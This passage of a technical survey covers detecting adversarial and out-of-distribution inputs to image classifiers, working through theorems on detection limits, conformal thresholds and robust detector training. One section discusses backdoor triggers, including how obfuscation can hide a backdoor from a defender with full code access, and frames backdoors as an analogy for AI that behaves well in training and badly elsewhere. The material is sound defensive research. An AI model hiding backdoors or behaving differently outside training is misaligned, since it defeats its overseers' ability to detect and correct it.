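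The inequality also gives a minimum TV for a given increase in error. Salvatore and colleagues tested a standard network whose accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.78% on clean pictures to 0% under attack with a budget of 8/255, so the TV between clean and attacked pictures is at least 0.948. If clean and attacked pictures are equally common, some single-input detector has an error rate of at most 2.6%, although the inequality doesn't show how to build it. The guarantee is weaker for robust networks. Among the networks whose accuracy the study reports, the most robust classified 71.07% of attacked pictures correctly, so the inequality can't guarantee a TV above 0.29.

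Zhang and colleagues use the theorem to explain why tests for a difference in distribution hold up against adaptive attacks. To evade such a test, an attacker must make attacked data resemble clean data, which limits the damage. The argument is valid for TV, but nobody can estimate TV reliably from a modest number of pictures, so their test uses a different statistic. In one ImageNet experiment, raising the threshold for that statistic from 0.025 to 0.03 cut accuracy under attack from 53.75% to 0.46%, presumably because the attacked batches now passed as clean. Accuracy on clean pictures was 78.61%, about 78 percentage points higher, so the TV between clean and attacked data was at least 0.78 even though the test detected no difference.

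The inequality also depends on the assumption about labels. *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy* (2021) considers a map that moves each point on one of two concentric spheres straight to the other. If both spheres are equally likely, the distribution of inputs stays the same, so the TV is 0. Yet a perfect classifier scored against the original labels would go from no errors to 100% errors. This doesn't contradict the inequality, because the map also changes each point's true label. A similar problem arises in real data with ambiguous inputs, such as a handwritten digit whose pixels don't show whether the writer meant a 4 or a 9.

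### An attack that nothing can detect

The inequality limits only average harm. Suppose clean data are uniform on [0, 1], the budget ε is 0.1, and the true label is constant within each of ten blocks of width 0.1. The attacker reflects every input within its block, so that 0.31 becomes 0.39 and vice versa. No input moves by more than 0.1.

The reflected inputs are also uniform on [0, 1], so the total variation distance (TV) between clean and attacked inputs is 0. A single-input detector flags attacked inputs exactly as often as clean ones, and a test on any number of independent inputs does no better. The attack doesn't change the average error either. If the classifier is wrong between 0.30 and 0.32 and right everywhere else, its error rate is 2% both before and after the attack.

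However, the system now gets different inputs wrong. Inputs between 0.38 and 0.40, which it used to get right, now land in the error region, while those between 0.30 and 0.32 move out of it and become correct. An attacker who wants the system to fail for a particular person whose input is 0.39 succeeds without leaving a statistical trace. Attacks of this kind can't harm more than 2% of inputs, because the share that lands in the error region has to stay the same.

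A more selective attacker would move only the inputs between 0.38 and 0.40. The error rate then rises from 2% to 4%. The attacked distribution has twice the normal density between 0.30 and 0.32 and none between 0.38 and 0.40, which gives a TV of 0.02. This is exactly the increase in error, so the inequality can't be improved in general.

A similar attack is possible in many dimensions on the spheres used by Gilmer and colleagues. A slight rotation moves every point a small distance, keeps it on its own sphere, and leaves the uniform distribution unchanged. Attacking a real image classifier this way would require a map that preserves the distribution of photographs, which is much harder to find.

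### An attack that stays inside the clean support

Suppose the classifier is wrong on 5% of clean data and the attacker can move every input into the error region. Let the errors fill the first twentieth of each of the same ten blocks, from 0 to 0.005, from 0.1 to 0.105, and so on. The attacker divides each input's distance from the start of its block by 20. For example, an input of 0.36 is 0.06 past the start of its block, so it moves to 0.303. The largest move is 0.095, which is within the budget.

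All the attacked inputs lie in the clean support, and the classifier gets every one of them wrong. The error rises from 5% to 100%, so the total variation distance (TV) between the clean and attacked distributions is at least 0.95. The attacked inputs are spread evenly over the error region at 20 times the clean density. The two distributions therefore share only the 5% of clean probability in that region, which makes TV exactly 0.95.

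A detector that flags the error region catches every attacked input at a false-alarm rate of 5%. These false alarms do little harm, since each is a clean input that the classifier would have got wrong anyway. Attacked inputs are equally over-represented everywhere in the region, so a detector limited to a false-alarm rate of 1% can flag only a fifth of it and catches 20% of the attacks, far below the general ceiling of 96%.

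An attacker can be less conspicuous by altering only some of the inputs. If the attacker alters a random tenth of them, the overall error rate is 14.5%, and the total variation distance between the incoming stream and clean data falls to 0.095. This makes the stream as a whole look more normal but doesn't make any single altered input harder to recognise.

The clean training data don't show where the error region is. They are uniform on [0, 1], so a detector that learned their support perfectly would accept both 0.303 and 0.36. The same is true for the spheres of Gilmer and colleagues, even though the TV there would be almost 1 if an attacker could move every point to an error. To detect such inputs one at a time, the builder has to know where the classifier errs.

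## Why robust detection is about as hard as robust classification

If a detector flagged exactly the inputs that a two-class classifier gets wrong, reversing the answer on every flagged input would remove all the errors. This fails with more than two classes, or if the detector also flags some correct answers. But Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a robust detector can still be turned into a robust classifier. The resulting classifier is guaranteed to withstand perturbations only half as large as the detector does, and the conversion may require an infeasible amount of computation.

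### Robust error with and without a reject option

Let *f* be an ordinary classifier, which gives every input a label, and let *x* be a clean input with true label *y*. The robust risk of *f* at distance ε is the share of clean inputs that an attacker with budget ε can turn into errors:

robust risk = P(some *x*′ within ε of *x* has *f*(*x*′) ≠ *y*).

The possible choices of *x*′ include *x* itself, so ordinary mistakes count too.

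A detector, in this setting, is a classifier *g* that may also reject an input. A single-input detector placed in front of a classifier works this way: the system rejects whatever the detector flags and otherwise returns the classifier's label. Its robust risk is

robust risk with rejection = P(*g*(*x*) ≠ *y*, or some *x*′ within ε of *x* gets a wrong label from *g*).

Rejecting an input counts as an error only if the input is clean and unaltered, so there is no penalty for rejecting an altered input, even if the change was harmless. A system that rejects everything scores zero because it rejects every clean input. The system doesn't have to flag an attacked input if it labels it correctly. Robust accuracy is one minus the robust risk in both cases.

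### Building a classifier from a detector

Suppose *g* has some robust risk with rejection at distance ε. Tramèr uses *g* to build a classifier. Given an input *z*, which an attacker may have changed, the classifier first runs *g* and returns its label if there is one. If *g* rejects *z*, the classifier searches all inputs within ε/2 of *z* for one that *g* accepts, and returns *g*'s label for that input. If it finds none, it guesses a label.

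This classifier's robust risk at distance ε/2 is no higher than the robust risk of *g* at distance ε. To see why, take a clean input *x* on which *g* is robust, and let the attacker move it to some *z* within ε/2. If *g* gives *z* a label, the label is right, because *z* is well within ε of *x*. If *g* rejects *z*, the search can't come up empty, because *x* itself lies within ε/2 of *z* and *g* labels it correctly. The search may find some other input *x*′ first, but by the triangle inequality

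*d*(*x*, *x*′) ≤ *d*(*x*, *z*) + *d*(*z*, *x*′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

So *x*′ is also within ε of *x*, where *g* never gives a wrong label. The classifier therefore fails only on clean inputs where *g* also fails. Because it copies *g*'s labels, it is at least as accurate as *g* on clean inputs.

For example, suppose inputs are numbers, with a clean cat at 0 and a clean dog at 10. The detector answers "cat" below 1 and "dog" from 9 upwards, and rejects everything between. An attacker who can change an input by at most 8 can move the cat as far as 8 and the dog as far as 2, and the detector rejects both. The classifier has no reject option, but it faces an attacker who can change an input by at most 4. If the attacker moves the cat to 4, the classifier searches all points within 4 of it, from 0 to 8, and the only label the detector gives there is "cat".

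Error-correcting codes work on the same principle. If a sender transmits each bit three times, the valid messages are 000 and 111. A receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because it takes three flips to turn one valid message into the other. The receiver can correct only one flip, by choosing the nearest valid message. Tramèr compares clean inputs to valid messages and the attacker's change to transmission errors.

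This argument depends on the distance between clean inputs of different classes, not on a gap between clean and adversarial inputs. If a cat image and a dog image are within ε of each other, no detector can be robust on both, since it would have to label the dog image "dog" as a clean input and either reject it or label it "cat" as a perturbed version of the cat image. The smallest distances that Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured between classes in CIFAR-10 are large enough to allow robustness at the usual perturbation budgets, so distance alone doesn't explain why robust systems are hard to build.

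### Building a detector from a classifier

The conversion also works in the other direction. Given a classifier *f* that is robust at distance ε/2, the new detector rejects an input if *f* assigns a different label to any point within ε/2 of it. Otherwise, the detector returns *f*'s label for the input.

If *f* is robust on a clean input *x*, every point within ε/2 of *x* has the right label, so the detector accepts *x* and labels it correctly. If an attacker moves *x* by up to ε, to *z*, the midpoint between them is within ε/2 of both. The midpoint has the right label because it is close enough to *x*. If the detector accepts *z*, then *z* has the same label as the midpoint, so it is also labeled correctly. In the cat and dog example, a classifier that switches labels at 5 produces the detector described above.

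Tramèr states both theorems for an arbitrary metric, but the second requires a midpoint between inputs, which some metrics don't provide. For example, if every two different inputs are at distance 1, any accurate classifier is robust at distance 1/2, but no detector can be robust at distance 1 if there are two or more classes. This hardly matters for images, because two images that differ by at most eight levels per colour value always have a third within four levels of both.

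This second conversion loses more accuracy on clean data, because the detector also rejects clean inputs too close to a decision boundary. The theorem guarantees a clean accuracy only as high as the classifier's robust accuracy. Still, the reject option has some value. On CIFAR-10, one classifier in Tramèr's comparison had a robust accuracy of 79% at 4/255 and 59% at 10/255. With unlimited computing time, converting it would give a detector with 79% robust accuracy at 8/255, twice the perturbation size at which the classifier reached 79%.

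### How much the computing time matters

Both conversions may have to search every input within ε/2. If ε/2 is four levels, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture can take up to nine levels, so there are up to about 10²⁹³¹ pictures to search. When *g* is a neural network, finding one that *g* accepts is a non-convex optimisation problem that no known method is guaranteed to solve. So nobody can use the theorem to build a practical classifier.

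However, the conversions need no additional training data, because they take a trained detector or classifier and change only how it handles inputs. They therefore preserve sample complexity, the number of training examples needed for a given error.

Whether a robust detector would be surprising therefore depends on whether unlimited computing time makes robust classification easier. Tramèr thinks it probably doesn't, at least with known techniques. On one artificial task with bell-curve data, robust classification provably needs more examples than ordinary classification, however much computing power is available. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 can also reach 100% robust accuracy on the training pictures, so its failures on test pictures seem to come from a shortage of data. This is reasonable evidence but not a proof, and on some artificial tasks computing time is the obstacle. Someone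 building a detector could accept the theorem and still hope the detector will be robust for a reason no fast classifier can exploit.

Limits on robust classification carry over to detectors if they hold for every classifier regardless of computing time, but not if they depend on limited computing time. For some tasks, any classifier with high clean accuracy has a robust risk of at least β at distance ε. On these tasks, any detector with the same clean accuracy has a robust risk with rejection of at least β at distance 2ε. (Tramèr prints ε/2 here, but the theorem gives 2ε.)

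Robust classifiers also lose clean accuracy in practice. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared them with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. On clean images, the robust classifiers were less accurate by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points on ImageNet.

### Checking a published claim

The theorem gives a quick test of whether a detector's reported results are plausible. If a paper reports 90% robust accuracy with rejection on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, its result implies that a slow classifier can reach 90% robust accuracy at 4/255 with no more training data. When Tramèr wrote, the best known classifier trained without external data reached about 79% at 4/255. The detector claim therefore deserves as much scepticism as a claim to have beaten the best classifier by about 11 points.

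Papers often report a false-alarm rate and a miss rate instead. A cautious conversion is

robust accuracy with rejection ≥ 1 − (false-alarm rate + miss rate + clean error).

For instance, one detector for CIFAR-10 had a false-alarm rate of up to 20%, a miss rate of up to 19% and a clean error of 5%. These add up to at most 44%, so its claimed robust accuracy was at least 56%. The sum may count some inputs twice, in which case the claimed accuracy is higher. An AUROC alone doesn't give a useful figure for robust accuracy.

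Tramèr applied the test to 14 detectors published between 2017 and 2021. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier with higher robust accuracy than the best one known, although none of the papers claimed such a result. Tramèr's abstract describes the implied classifiers as far beyond the state of the art, which is true of most of the 12. One detector's results, for example, implied 75% robust accuracy, when the best classifier had 30%. For three detectors the margin was small: 98% against 94%, 43% against 36%, and 7% against 5%.

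Most of the 14 papers had tested their detectors only on fixed attacks, and Tramèr treated those results as if they described the worst case. A paper that reports only its detector's success rate against one attack doesn't contradict the theorem, but it is a mistake to conclude that the detector would catch other attacks too. Many early detectors failed once researchers tried adaptive attacks on them.

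Robust classifiers have improved since then, so some of these claims might look less extraordinary today. Bunzel reports that the best entries on RobustBench, a public list of robust classifiers tested with AutoAttack, had a robust accuracy of 75.28% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 62.12% on ImageNet at 4/255. Both use the *MeanSparse* (2024) method, which takes an adversarially trained network and suppresses small variations of each feature around its mean.

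These budgets rarely equal half the budget of an old detector, but a comparison is often still possible because a classifier's robust accuracy can't rise as the budget grows. For example, 81% at 10/255 implies at least 81% at 8/255. The table covers the eight claims about CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in which the size of an attack is the largest change to any colour value.

| Detector's claim | Implied classifier | Best classifier in Tramèr's comparison | Best on the 2026 list | Does the claim still exceed the best? |
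|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 96% at 4/255 | 96% at 2/255 | 85% | At most 95.23% at any budget | Yes |
| CIFAR-10, 66% at 8/255 | 66% at 4/255 | 79% | At least 75.28% at 4/255 | No |
| CIFAR-10, 81% at 20/255 | 81% at 10/255 | 59% | 75.28% at 8/255 | Yes |
| CIFAR-10, 80% at 26/255 | 80% at 13/255 | 44% | 75.28% at 8/255 | Yes |
| ImageNet, 68% at 2/255 | 68% at 1/255 | 55% | Between 62.12% and 81.48% at 1/255 | Unclear |
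| ImageNet, 30% at 2/255 | 30% at 1/255 | 55% | At least 62.12% at 1/255 | No |
| ImageNet, 76% at 10/255 | 76% at 5/255 | 30% | 62.12% at 4/255 | Yes |
| ImageNet, 7% at 26/255 | 7% at 13/255 | 5% | At most 62.12% at 13/255 | Unclear |

The upper limits of 95.23% and 81.48% are the highest clean accuracies of any robust classifier on the two lists. Of the six claims in the table that originally exceeded the best classifier, four still do, and the list is inconclusive for the other two. The comparison favors the detectors, because about a quarter of the listed CIFAR-10 classifiers were trained on extra data. But the newest entry dates from 2024, and better classifiers may exist outside the list.

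The list gives no figure for CIFAR-10 at 4/255, so it doesn't settle the example of 90% with rejection at 8/255 either. Linear interpolation between the leading classifier's clean accuracy of 93.6% and its 75.28% at 8/255 gives about 84% at 4/255, but that is only a guess. A better way to judge a new detector is to download a leading robust classifier and attack it at half the detector's budget.

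Certified defences avoid the problem of weak attacks because they come with a proof that no attack within the budget succeeds on a given input. Tramèr compared a certified classifier with a certified detector on CIFAR-10. The classifier had a certified robust accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and the detector had 37% at 8/255. At twice those budgets, the figures were 33% and 32%. These results agree well with the factor of two in the theorem, though two pairs of numbers are not much evidence. Certification also gives a practical version of the second conversion, in which the detector rejects every input whose label it cannot certify. It will reject some inputs unnecessarily, because certification can fail even when the label is robust.

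### Detection and mitigation

A system can also respond to an attack by giving the right answer, whether or not it notices anything wrong. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, call this mitigation and compare it with detection in a game with no perturbation budget. A trainer learns a model from labelled samples and hands it to an attacker, who sends back a batch of *q* inputs. In defence by detection, the defender returns one bit to flag or accept the whole batch. It must rarely flag a batch of clean inputs or accept a batch on which the model makes too many errors. In defence by mitigation, the defender returns its own answers along with the bit, and those answers must be mostly right unless it flags the batch.

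The detector thus judges a set of inputs and doesn't indicate which of them are bad. The definition allows *q* = 1, which gives a single-input detector, but larger batches make the attacker's task harder. For example, an attacker who has found one bad input can't fill a batch with copies of it, because the repetition would be easy to notice.

Gluch and Goldwasser prove that, for classification, a defence by detection exists exactly when a defence by mitigation does. Turning detection into mitigation is trivial, since the defender can return the model's own answers together with the detector's bit. To turn mitigation into detection, the detector runs the mitigation method and compares its answers with the model's. Each input has only one right answer, so if both sets of answers are nearly all right, they agree on nearly every input. If they disagree on many inputs, the detector flags the batch.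 The error bounds get worse only by constant factors.

This conversion is fast, unlike Tramèr's, but the result is weaker in one respect because a defender that mitigates may still flag inputs. Tramèr's theorem removes the reject option altogether, which is why it needs the search and the smaller budget.

Comparing answers doesn't work for generative tasks, where an input can have many valid outputs. Two good models may answer the same request differently, so a disagreement doesn't show that either is wrong. Gluch and Goldwasser construct a generative task on which mitigation is possible but detection is not.

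Inputs in this task have levels of difficulty, and a valid output for an input of level *k* is an input of level at least *k* + √*k*, rounded down. Reaching higher levels takes more training samples, so a model trained on *K* samples fails at some level around *K*. The attacker starts with an easy input and repeatedly feeds the model's outputs back into it until the model fails. This takes very few samples because the model generates the harder inputs. The attacker then encrypts the hard input. Half of all clean inputs are also encrypted, so a detector cannot distinguish it from them, even with far more samples than the trainer had.

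After the attacker has committed to an input, a defender that mitigates can draw roughly √*K* fresh samples and use them to train a slightly stronger model. This model can answer anything the attacker could have extracted from the first one. The defence works because the attacker never had access to the stronger model. It assumes the attacker has far fewer than *K* samples.

The proof relies on three cryptographic tools. Identity-based fully homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted data without decrypting it, with keys tied to identities. Publicly verifiable zk-SNARKs are short proofs that anyone can check and that reveal nothing except that a statement is true. Strongly unforgeable signatures prevent anyone without the secret key from producing new signatures, even for a message that already has one. The theorem shows that the equivalence for classifiers cannot hold for generative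 models in general. It doesn't show that harmful requests to a chatbot are undetectable, because the task exists only to prove the separation and looks nothing like ordinary text generation.

### When the detector can inspect the model

The attacks discussed so far change only the input. In a backdoor attack, someone changes the model so that it gives a different answer on certain inputs, called triggers. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2025) studies how to remove backdoors without detecting them. *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) examines when a defender can recognise a trigger as it arrives.

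They define this as a game. The attacker, who knows the detection method, picks a distribution of inputs and a function *f* with outputs 0 and 1 from a known class. A trigger is then drawn at random from the distribution. The attacker replaces *f* with another function from the class that disagrees with *f* on the trigger but on at most a share η of inputs overall. (Christiano and colleagues write ε for this share, which is not a perturbation budget.) With equal probability, the defender receives either the original function and a random input, or the altered function and the trigger, and must decide which. The defender can read the function's full description and draw more inputs labelled by it.

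The trigger comes from the same distribution as ordinary inputs, so a detector that looks only at the input flags triggers exactly as often as clean inputs. Any evidence that an input is a trigger has to come from the input and the model together.

The attacker must choose the original function *f* before seeing the trigger, or the defender may have no chance. Suppose each function in the class outputs 1 on a single input and 0 everywhere else. An attacker who knew the trigger could choose the *f* that outputs 1 on it, then replace *f* with a function that outputs 1 on another random input instead. The altered function and the trigger would look just like an ordinary function and an ordinary input.

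Without limits on computing time, the defender's chance of success depends mainly on the VC dimension *d* of the class, a measure of complexity that also determines whether a class is learnable from labelled examples. Christiano and colleagues prove that, if a backdoor affects a fraction η of inputs, some method wins with probability at least 1 − 15*d*η. They also prove that no method can guarantee more than 1 − (*d* − 1)η/2, or one half if that is larger, since guessing always achieves one half. For *d* = 1,000 and a backdoor that affects one input in a million, the best guarantee is therefore between 98.5% and 99.95%. If the backdoor affects one input in a thousand, an attacker can limit the defender's chance of success to just over one half.

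In the winning method, the defender repeatedly draws a new small sample of inputs labelled by the given model, relearns the function from it, and predicts the label of the suspicious input. The defender rejects the input if most predictions differ from the model's label. Each sample needs many more than *d* examples to predict well, but must be small enough to miss the altered inputs most of the time. Both are possible only if η is much smaller than 1/*d*. A large neural network can have a VC dimension in the millions or more, so the guarantee would cover only extremely rare triggers.

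This method takes exponential time in general. If an algorithm can learn the class efficiently, the defender can use it instead to detect triggers efficiently. But Christiano and colleagues show that efficient detection is impossible for the class of all polynomial-size circuits if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. One-way functions are easy to compute and hard to invert. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the results for two programs with the same behaviour. An attacker can then change the answer on a single input and hide the change from a defender who has all of the code.

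Decision trees are a more hopeful case. A tree applies yes-or-no tests to an input and outputs the answer at the leaf it reaches. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to count the different tests on the path and reject the input if there are too many. For a tree with 1,000 leaves and an allowed error of 1%, the limit is 17 tests. Leaves that deep each receive less than 0.001% of inputs, so together they account for less than 1%. Changing the answer at a shallow leaf would alter the function on too many inputs, so the attacker's trigger has to lead to a deep one. This guarantee requires η to be below one in ten billion. The check uses no labelled examples and takes no longer than running the tree once, which makes it much faster than any learning algorithm for such trees.

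Christiano and colleagues call a detector mechanistic if it uses the way the model computes its answer, as this one does. They are interested in backdoors partly as an analogy for an AI system that behaves well in training and badly elsewhere. They acknowledge that the analogy is imperfect, because ordinary training doesn't pick the trigger at random. A detector that relearns the model might repeat whatever went wrong in training, which is one reason they hope for more mechanistic methods.

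### Cases the theorems do not cover

Tramèr's theorem doesn't rule out a fast detector on a task where every robust classifier is slow. A fast version of the conversion would rule this out, but Tramèr considers such a version implausible, at least with the search described above. The theorem extends easily to randomised systems, so adding randomness to the detector doesn't avoid it.

The proof also requires a distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality. An attacker who puts a printed sticker on an object can change a patch of neighbouring pixels by any amount, and researchers usually measure the attack by the size of the patch. Two small patches in opposite corners of a picture don't fit inside one patch of twice the size, so this measure violates the triangle inequality and the proof doesn't apply.

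For backdoors, Christiano and colleagues leave open whether efficient detection is possible for circuits with few layers, which are hard to learn under a standard cryptographic assumption. They also suggest giving the defender information about how the model was made. In their proof for general circuits, the attacker builds the altered program from a secret key, and a defender with that key could easily find the trigger. Someone who trained a model and kept the data and training records may be in a similar position.

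Tramèr's theorem also does not cover tests on batches. The conversion runs the detector on altered pictures one at a time and requires each result to depend only on that picture. A batch test does not produce such results, so its success does not imply a robust classifier.

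## Designing a single-input detector without a gap

A single-input detector that can't rely on a gap will make errors, and its builder has to decide how many false alarms and missed adversarial inputs to accept. The false-alarm rate is easier to control because it depends only on clean inputs, which the builder has.

### Setting the false-alarm rate

The builder first splits the clean data into a training set, used to fit the detector's score, and a calibration set, used to choose the threshold. Choosing the threshold on the training set would make it too strict, because a model usually scores its training inputs as more normal than new ones.

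Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, explain how to turn any such score into a p-value with a guarantee. If lower scores mean more abnormal inputs and the calibration set has *n* inputs, then

p-value = (1 + number of calibration scores at or below the new score) / (*n* + 1).

For a false-alarm rate of 5%, the detector flags an input if its p-value is at most 0.05. With 999 calibration inputs, that happens when at most 49 of them score as low as or lower than the new one. If the new input is clean, its score and the 999 others are independent draws from the same distribution, so it is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 and has a 5% chance of being among the 50 lowest.

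This argument works for any score and any clean distribution, but it requires that clean inputs in use follow the same distribution as the calibration set, which stops being true when a sensor wears out. Flagging anything at the 5% level also requires at least 19 calibration inputs, because the p-value can't be lower than 1/(*n* + 1).

The 5% is an average over possible calibration sets, but a builder usually has only one. With 999 inputs, the actual false-alarm rate lies between about 3.7% and 6.4% for 95% of calibration sets. The relative error shrinks roughly as 1/√(*n* × target rate), so low targets need a lot of data. For a target of 0.1%, 999 inputs leave a 5% chance that the actual rate is above 0.3%. With 100,000 inputs, the typical error is about a tenth of the target.

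Bates and colleagues also offer adjusted p-values that are valid at every threshold for, say, 90% of calibration sets. With 1,000 calibration inputs, the adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038, so the detector flags fewer inputs and loses some power.

None of this limits the number of missed attacks. A random score that ignores the input has the same guarantee, and it catches 5% of attacks. The guarantee also doesn't cover clean pictures that an attacker alters to set off alarms, since those no longer come from the clean distribution.

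### How many alarms are right

Suppose an attacker has altered 10 of 1,000 inputs. A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate and 90% power flags 9 of the altered inputs and about 50 of the 990 clean ones, so only about 15% of its alarms are correct.

Even if the detector caught all 10 attacks, the share of correct alarms would rise to only 17%. Lowering the false-alarm rate helps much more. At 90% power, half of the alarms are correct if the false-alarm rate is 0.9%, and nine in ten are correct if it is 0.1%. But 90% power at a 0.1% false-alarm rate requires a total variation distance (TV) of at least 0.899 between clean and attacked inputs, because power cannot exceed the false-alarm rate plus TV.

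An operator who can wait for a group of inputs can directly limit the share of alarms that are wrong. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure ranks the group's p-values and uses the ranking to set the threshold. Bates and colleagues prove that this limit holds with conformal p-values, again on average over calibration sets. To flag 10 inputs out of 1,000 and expect at most 10% of alarms to be wrong, the procedure needs ten p-values of 0.001 or less. With 999 calibration inputs, each of the ten has to score lower than every calibration input. Whether an input is flagged then depends on the others in the group, so this is no longer strictly a single-input detector.

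### Many observations of one input

The next choice is what the score should measure. One option is to make many observations of the same input and combine them.

*Detecting Adversarial Data by Probing Multiple Perturbations Using Expected Perturbation Score* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) does this with a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to remove noise from pictures. For any noisy picture, such a model estimates the direction in which the probability density of clean pictures with added noise rises fastest. The detector adds noise to the incoming picture at many different strengths, uses the model to estimate this direction each time, and averages the results. The average is the expected perturbation score (EPS), which has one number for each pixel value in the picture.

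The detector then uses a learned measure of similarity to compare the picture's EPS with those of a set of clean pictures, and flags the picture if they differ too much. For data that follow a bell curve, the paper proves that adding a fixed perturbation shifts the mean of the EPS but leaves its spread unchanged. Photographs don't follow a bell curve, and attackers choose a new perturbation for each one, so the support for the method comes mainly from experiments.

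On ImageNet with a budget of 4/255, EPS detection reached an AUROC of 1.000 against all twelve attacks tested. With a budget of 1/255, it scored between 0.955 and 1.000. It also detected attacks made for a different classifier. On one such attack, its AUROC stayed at 1.000, while the AUROC of an older detector based on the density of a network's features fell from 0.972 to 0.600.

The added noise explains only a small part of the improvement. When Zhang and colleagues left it out, the AUROC at 1/255 fell by about two percentage points on average and five at most. When they compared raw pictures without the diffusion model, the AUROC at 4/255 was only about 0.71. Most of the improvement therefore comes from what the model has learned about clean pictures.

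The similarity measure was trained on 20,000 attacked pictures as well as clean ones, so the detector does not rely on clean data alone, though most of the attacks in the test were new to it. Each test used only 500 clean and 500 attacked pictures. Even if no clean picture had set off an alarm, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.6%, or about 6 false alarms in the example with 10 attacks.

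The attacks also targeted only the classifier. If the results held against every possible attack at 4/255, Tramèr's conversion would turn the system into a slow classifier that is about as accurate under attack at 2/255 as on clean pictures. That would be remarkable, so a builder should assume that an attacker who knows about the detector would do better.

A second method, *DisCoPatch* (Caetano, Viviers and colleagues, 2025), takes 64 random squares of 64 by 64 pixels from one 256 by 256 picture, and a network scores each square. Inside the network, batch normalisation rescales every feature by its mean and standard deviation across the squares. Because all the squares come from the same picture, these statistics describe that picture alone. The final score is the average over the squares.

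The network learns by distinguishing real patches from ones made by an image generator. Some of the generated patches are blurry copies of real ones, and others are entirely new and often have too much fine detail. This teaches the network to detect when a picture has too little or too much fine detail.

With ImageNet as the clean data, the detector did especially well on pictures with blur, noise and other ordinary corruptions, which were not attacks. Caetano and colleagues give an AUROC of 0.972 in their main table and 0.955 in their abstract, compared with 0.913 for the best other detector. At a 5% false-alarm rate, their detector missed 10.6% of the corrupted pictures.

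The detector also reached 0.958 on SSB-hard, even though about two-fifths of its pictures show ImageNet objects. So the detector may be responding partly to how the pictures were collected or processed, a signal that would help little in detecting new classes photographed with the same camera.

Using more than 64 patches brought no noticeable improvement. This makes sense because 64 patches contain four times as many pixels as the picture, so further patches mostly repeat pixels the network has already processed.

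The same limit applies to any method of this kind. Adding noise, cropping and averaging are all computations on one input, so a rule based on their results is still a single-input rule, perhaps with some randomness. Its power cannot exceed the false-alarm rate plus TV. More observations can at most bring its power closer to that of the best single-input rule.

In the earlier example, two bell curves have a standard deviation of 1 and means one unit apart. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the ceiling on power is 43%, and the best detector reaches 26%. If a detector sees the input only through copies with added noise, also with a standard deviation of 1, its power is 17% with one copy, 23% with four and just under 26% with a hundred. Beyond that, more copies add almost nothing, because their average is already very close to the input itself. Four separate inputs from the same source would allow a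 power of 64%, because each one adds new information about the source.

### Training against attacks on the detector

An attacker can also target the detector itself. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Data* (Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this from attacks on the classifier. It defines a detector as robust if small changes to an input never alter the detector's decision. A robust detector is therefore designed to accept adversarial inputs made from clean pictures, and the classifier has to label them correctly.

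Common OOD detectors do not help much against attacks on the classifier either. In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) examined 16 detectors that work with an already trained classifier and rated only two as even partly robust.

One remedy is to include attacks in training. *HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) starts from outlier exposure, which trains a classifier on clean pictures and separate outliers. The classifier learns to give clean pictures the right label and to assign equal probabilities to all classes for outliers. A detector can then flag pictures whose class probabilities are spread out. HALO also penalizes any change in these probabilities when an attacker perturbs a clean picture or an outlier. A further term, which uses pictures perturbed twice as far, keeps the training from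 reducing accuracy on unaltered data too much.

A toy example shows why both kinds of perturbed picture are necessary. The inputs are points on a plane, with the two clean classes in two squares in the middle and outliers in squares at the upper left and lower right. The researchers trained four small networks on 1,000 points. The one trained with ordinary outlier exposure separated all the unaltered points, but small changes could push some across its boundaries. Perturbing only clean points in training protected those points but not the outliers, and perturbing only outliers did the reverse. The network trained on both kinds of perturbed point correctly classified every point an attacker could reach.

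A perfect robust detector exists for the squares in this example, so the gap between clean points and outliers must be at least twice the budget. Real images are not guaranteed to have a gap this large. The table gives AUROCs from the main experiment, with CIFAR-10 as the clean data and a budget of 8/255. ATOM is an older method that perturbs only outliers during training.

| OOD data | Method | No attack | Clean pictures attacked | OOD pictures attacked | Both attacked |
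|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Outlier exposure | 0.906 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| CIFAR-100 | ATOM | 0.914 | 0.033 | 0.498 | 0.001 |
| CIFAR-100 | HALO | 0.834 | 0.669 | 0.675 | 0.489 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | Outlier exposure | 0.997 | 0.042 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | ATOM | 0.989 | 0.257 | 0.513 | 0.000 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | HALO | 0.946 | 0.809 | 0.823 | 0.619 |

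An AUROC near zero means that the attacker has almost completely reversed the ranking, so that OOD pictures are rated as cleaner than the clean ones. HALO prevents this, but it does worse than the other two methods when nobody attacks. When the attacker changes both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 pictures, HALO does slightly worse than chance. It beats the other robust methods on every OOD collection except MNIST, one of the six, where another method has an AUROC of 0.955 with both sides under attack, compared with 0.771 for HALO.

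Stronger attacks might lower these numbers. Lyons Keenan and colleagues used a standard 40-step attack. Another study used several attacks with many starting points, and ATOM's AUROC on attacked house numbers was only 0.241, although the budget was less than a third as large. Stronger attacks are a plausible reason for the lower score, but the comparison isn't exact because that study also trained ATOM on different outliers.

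### What a certificate covers

The other study, *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021), used better attacks to break two published defences, including ATOM. It then introduced ProoD, a detector with a mathematical guarantee.

ProoD combines an ordinary classifier with a small second network that estimates the probability *m* that a picture is clean. For each of *K* classes,

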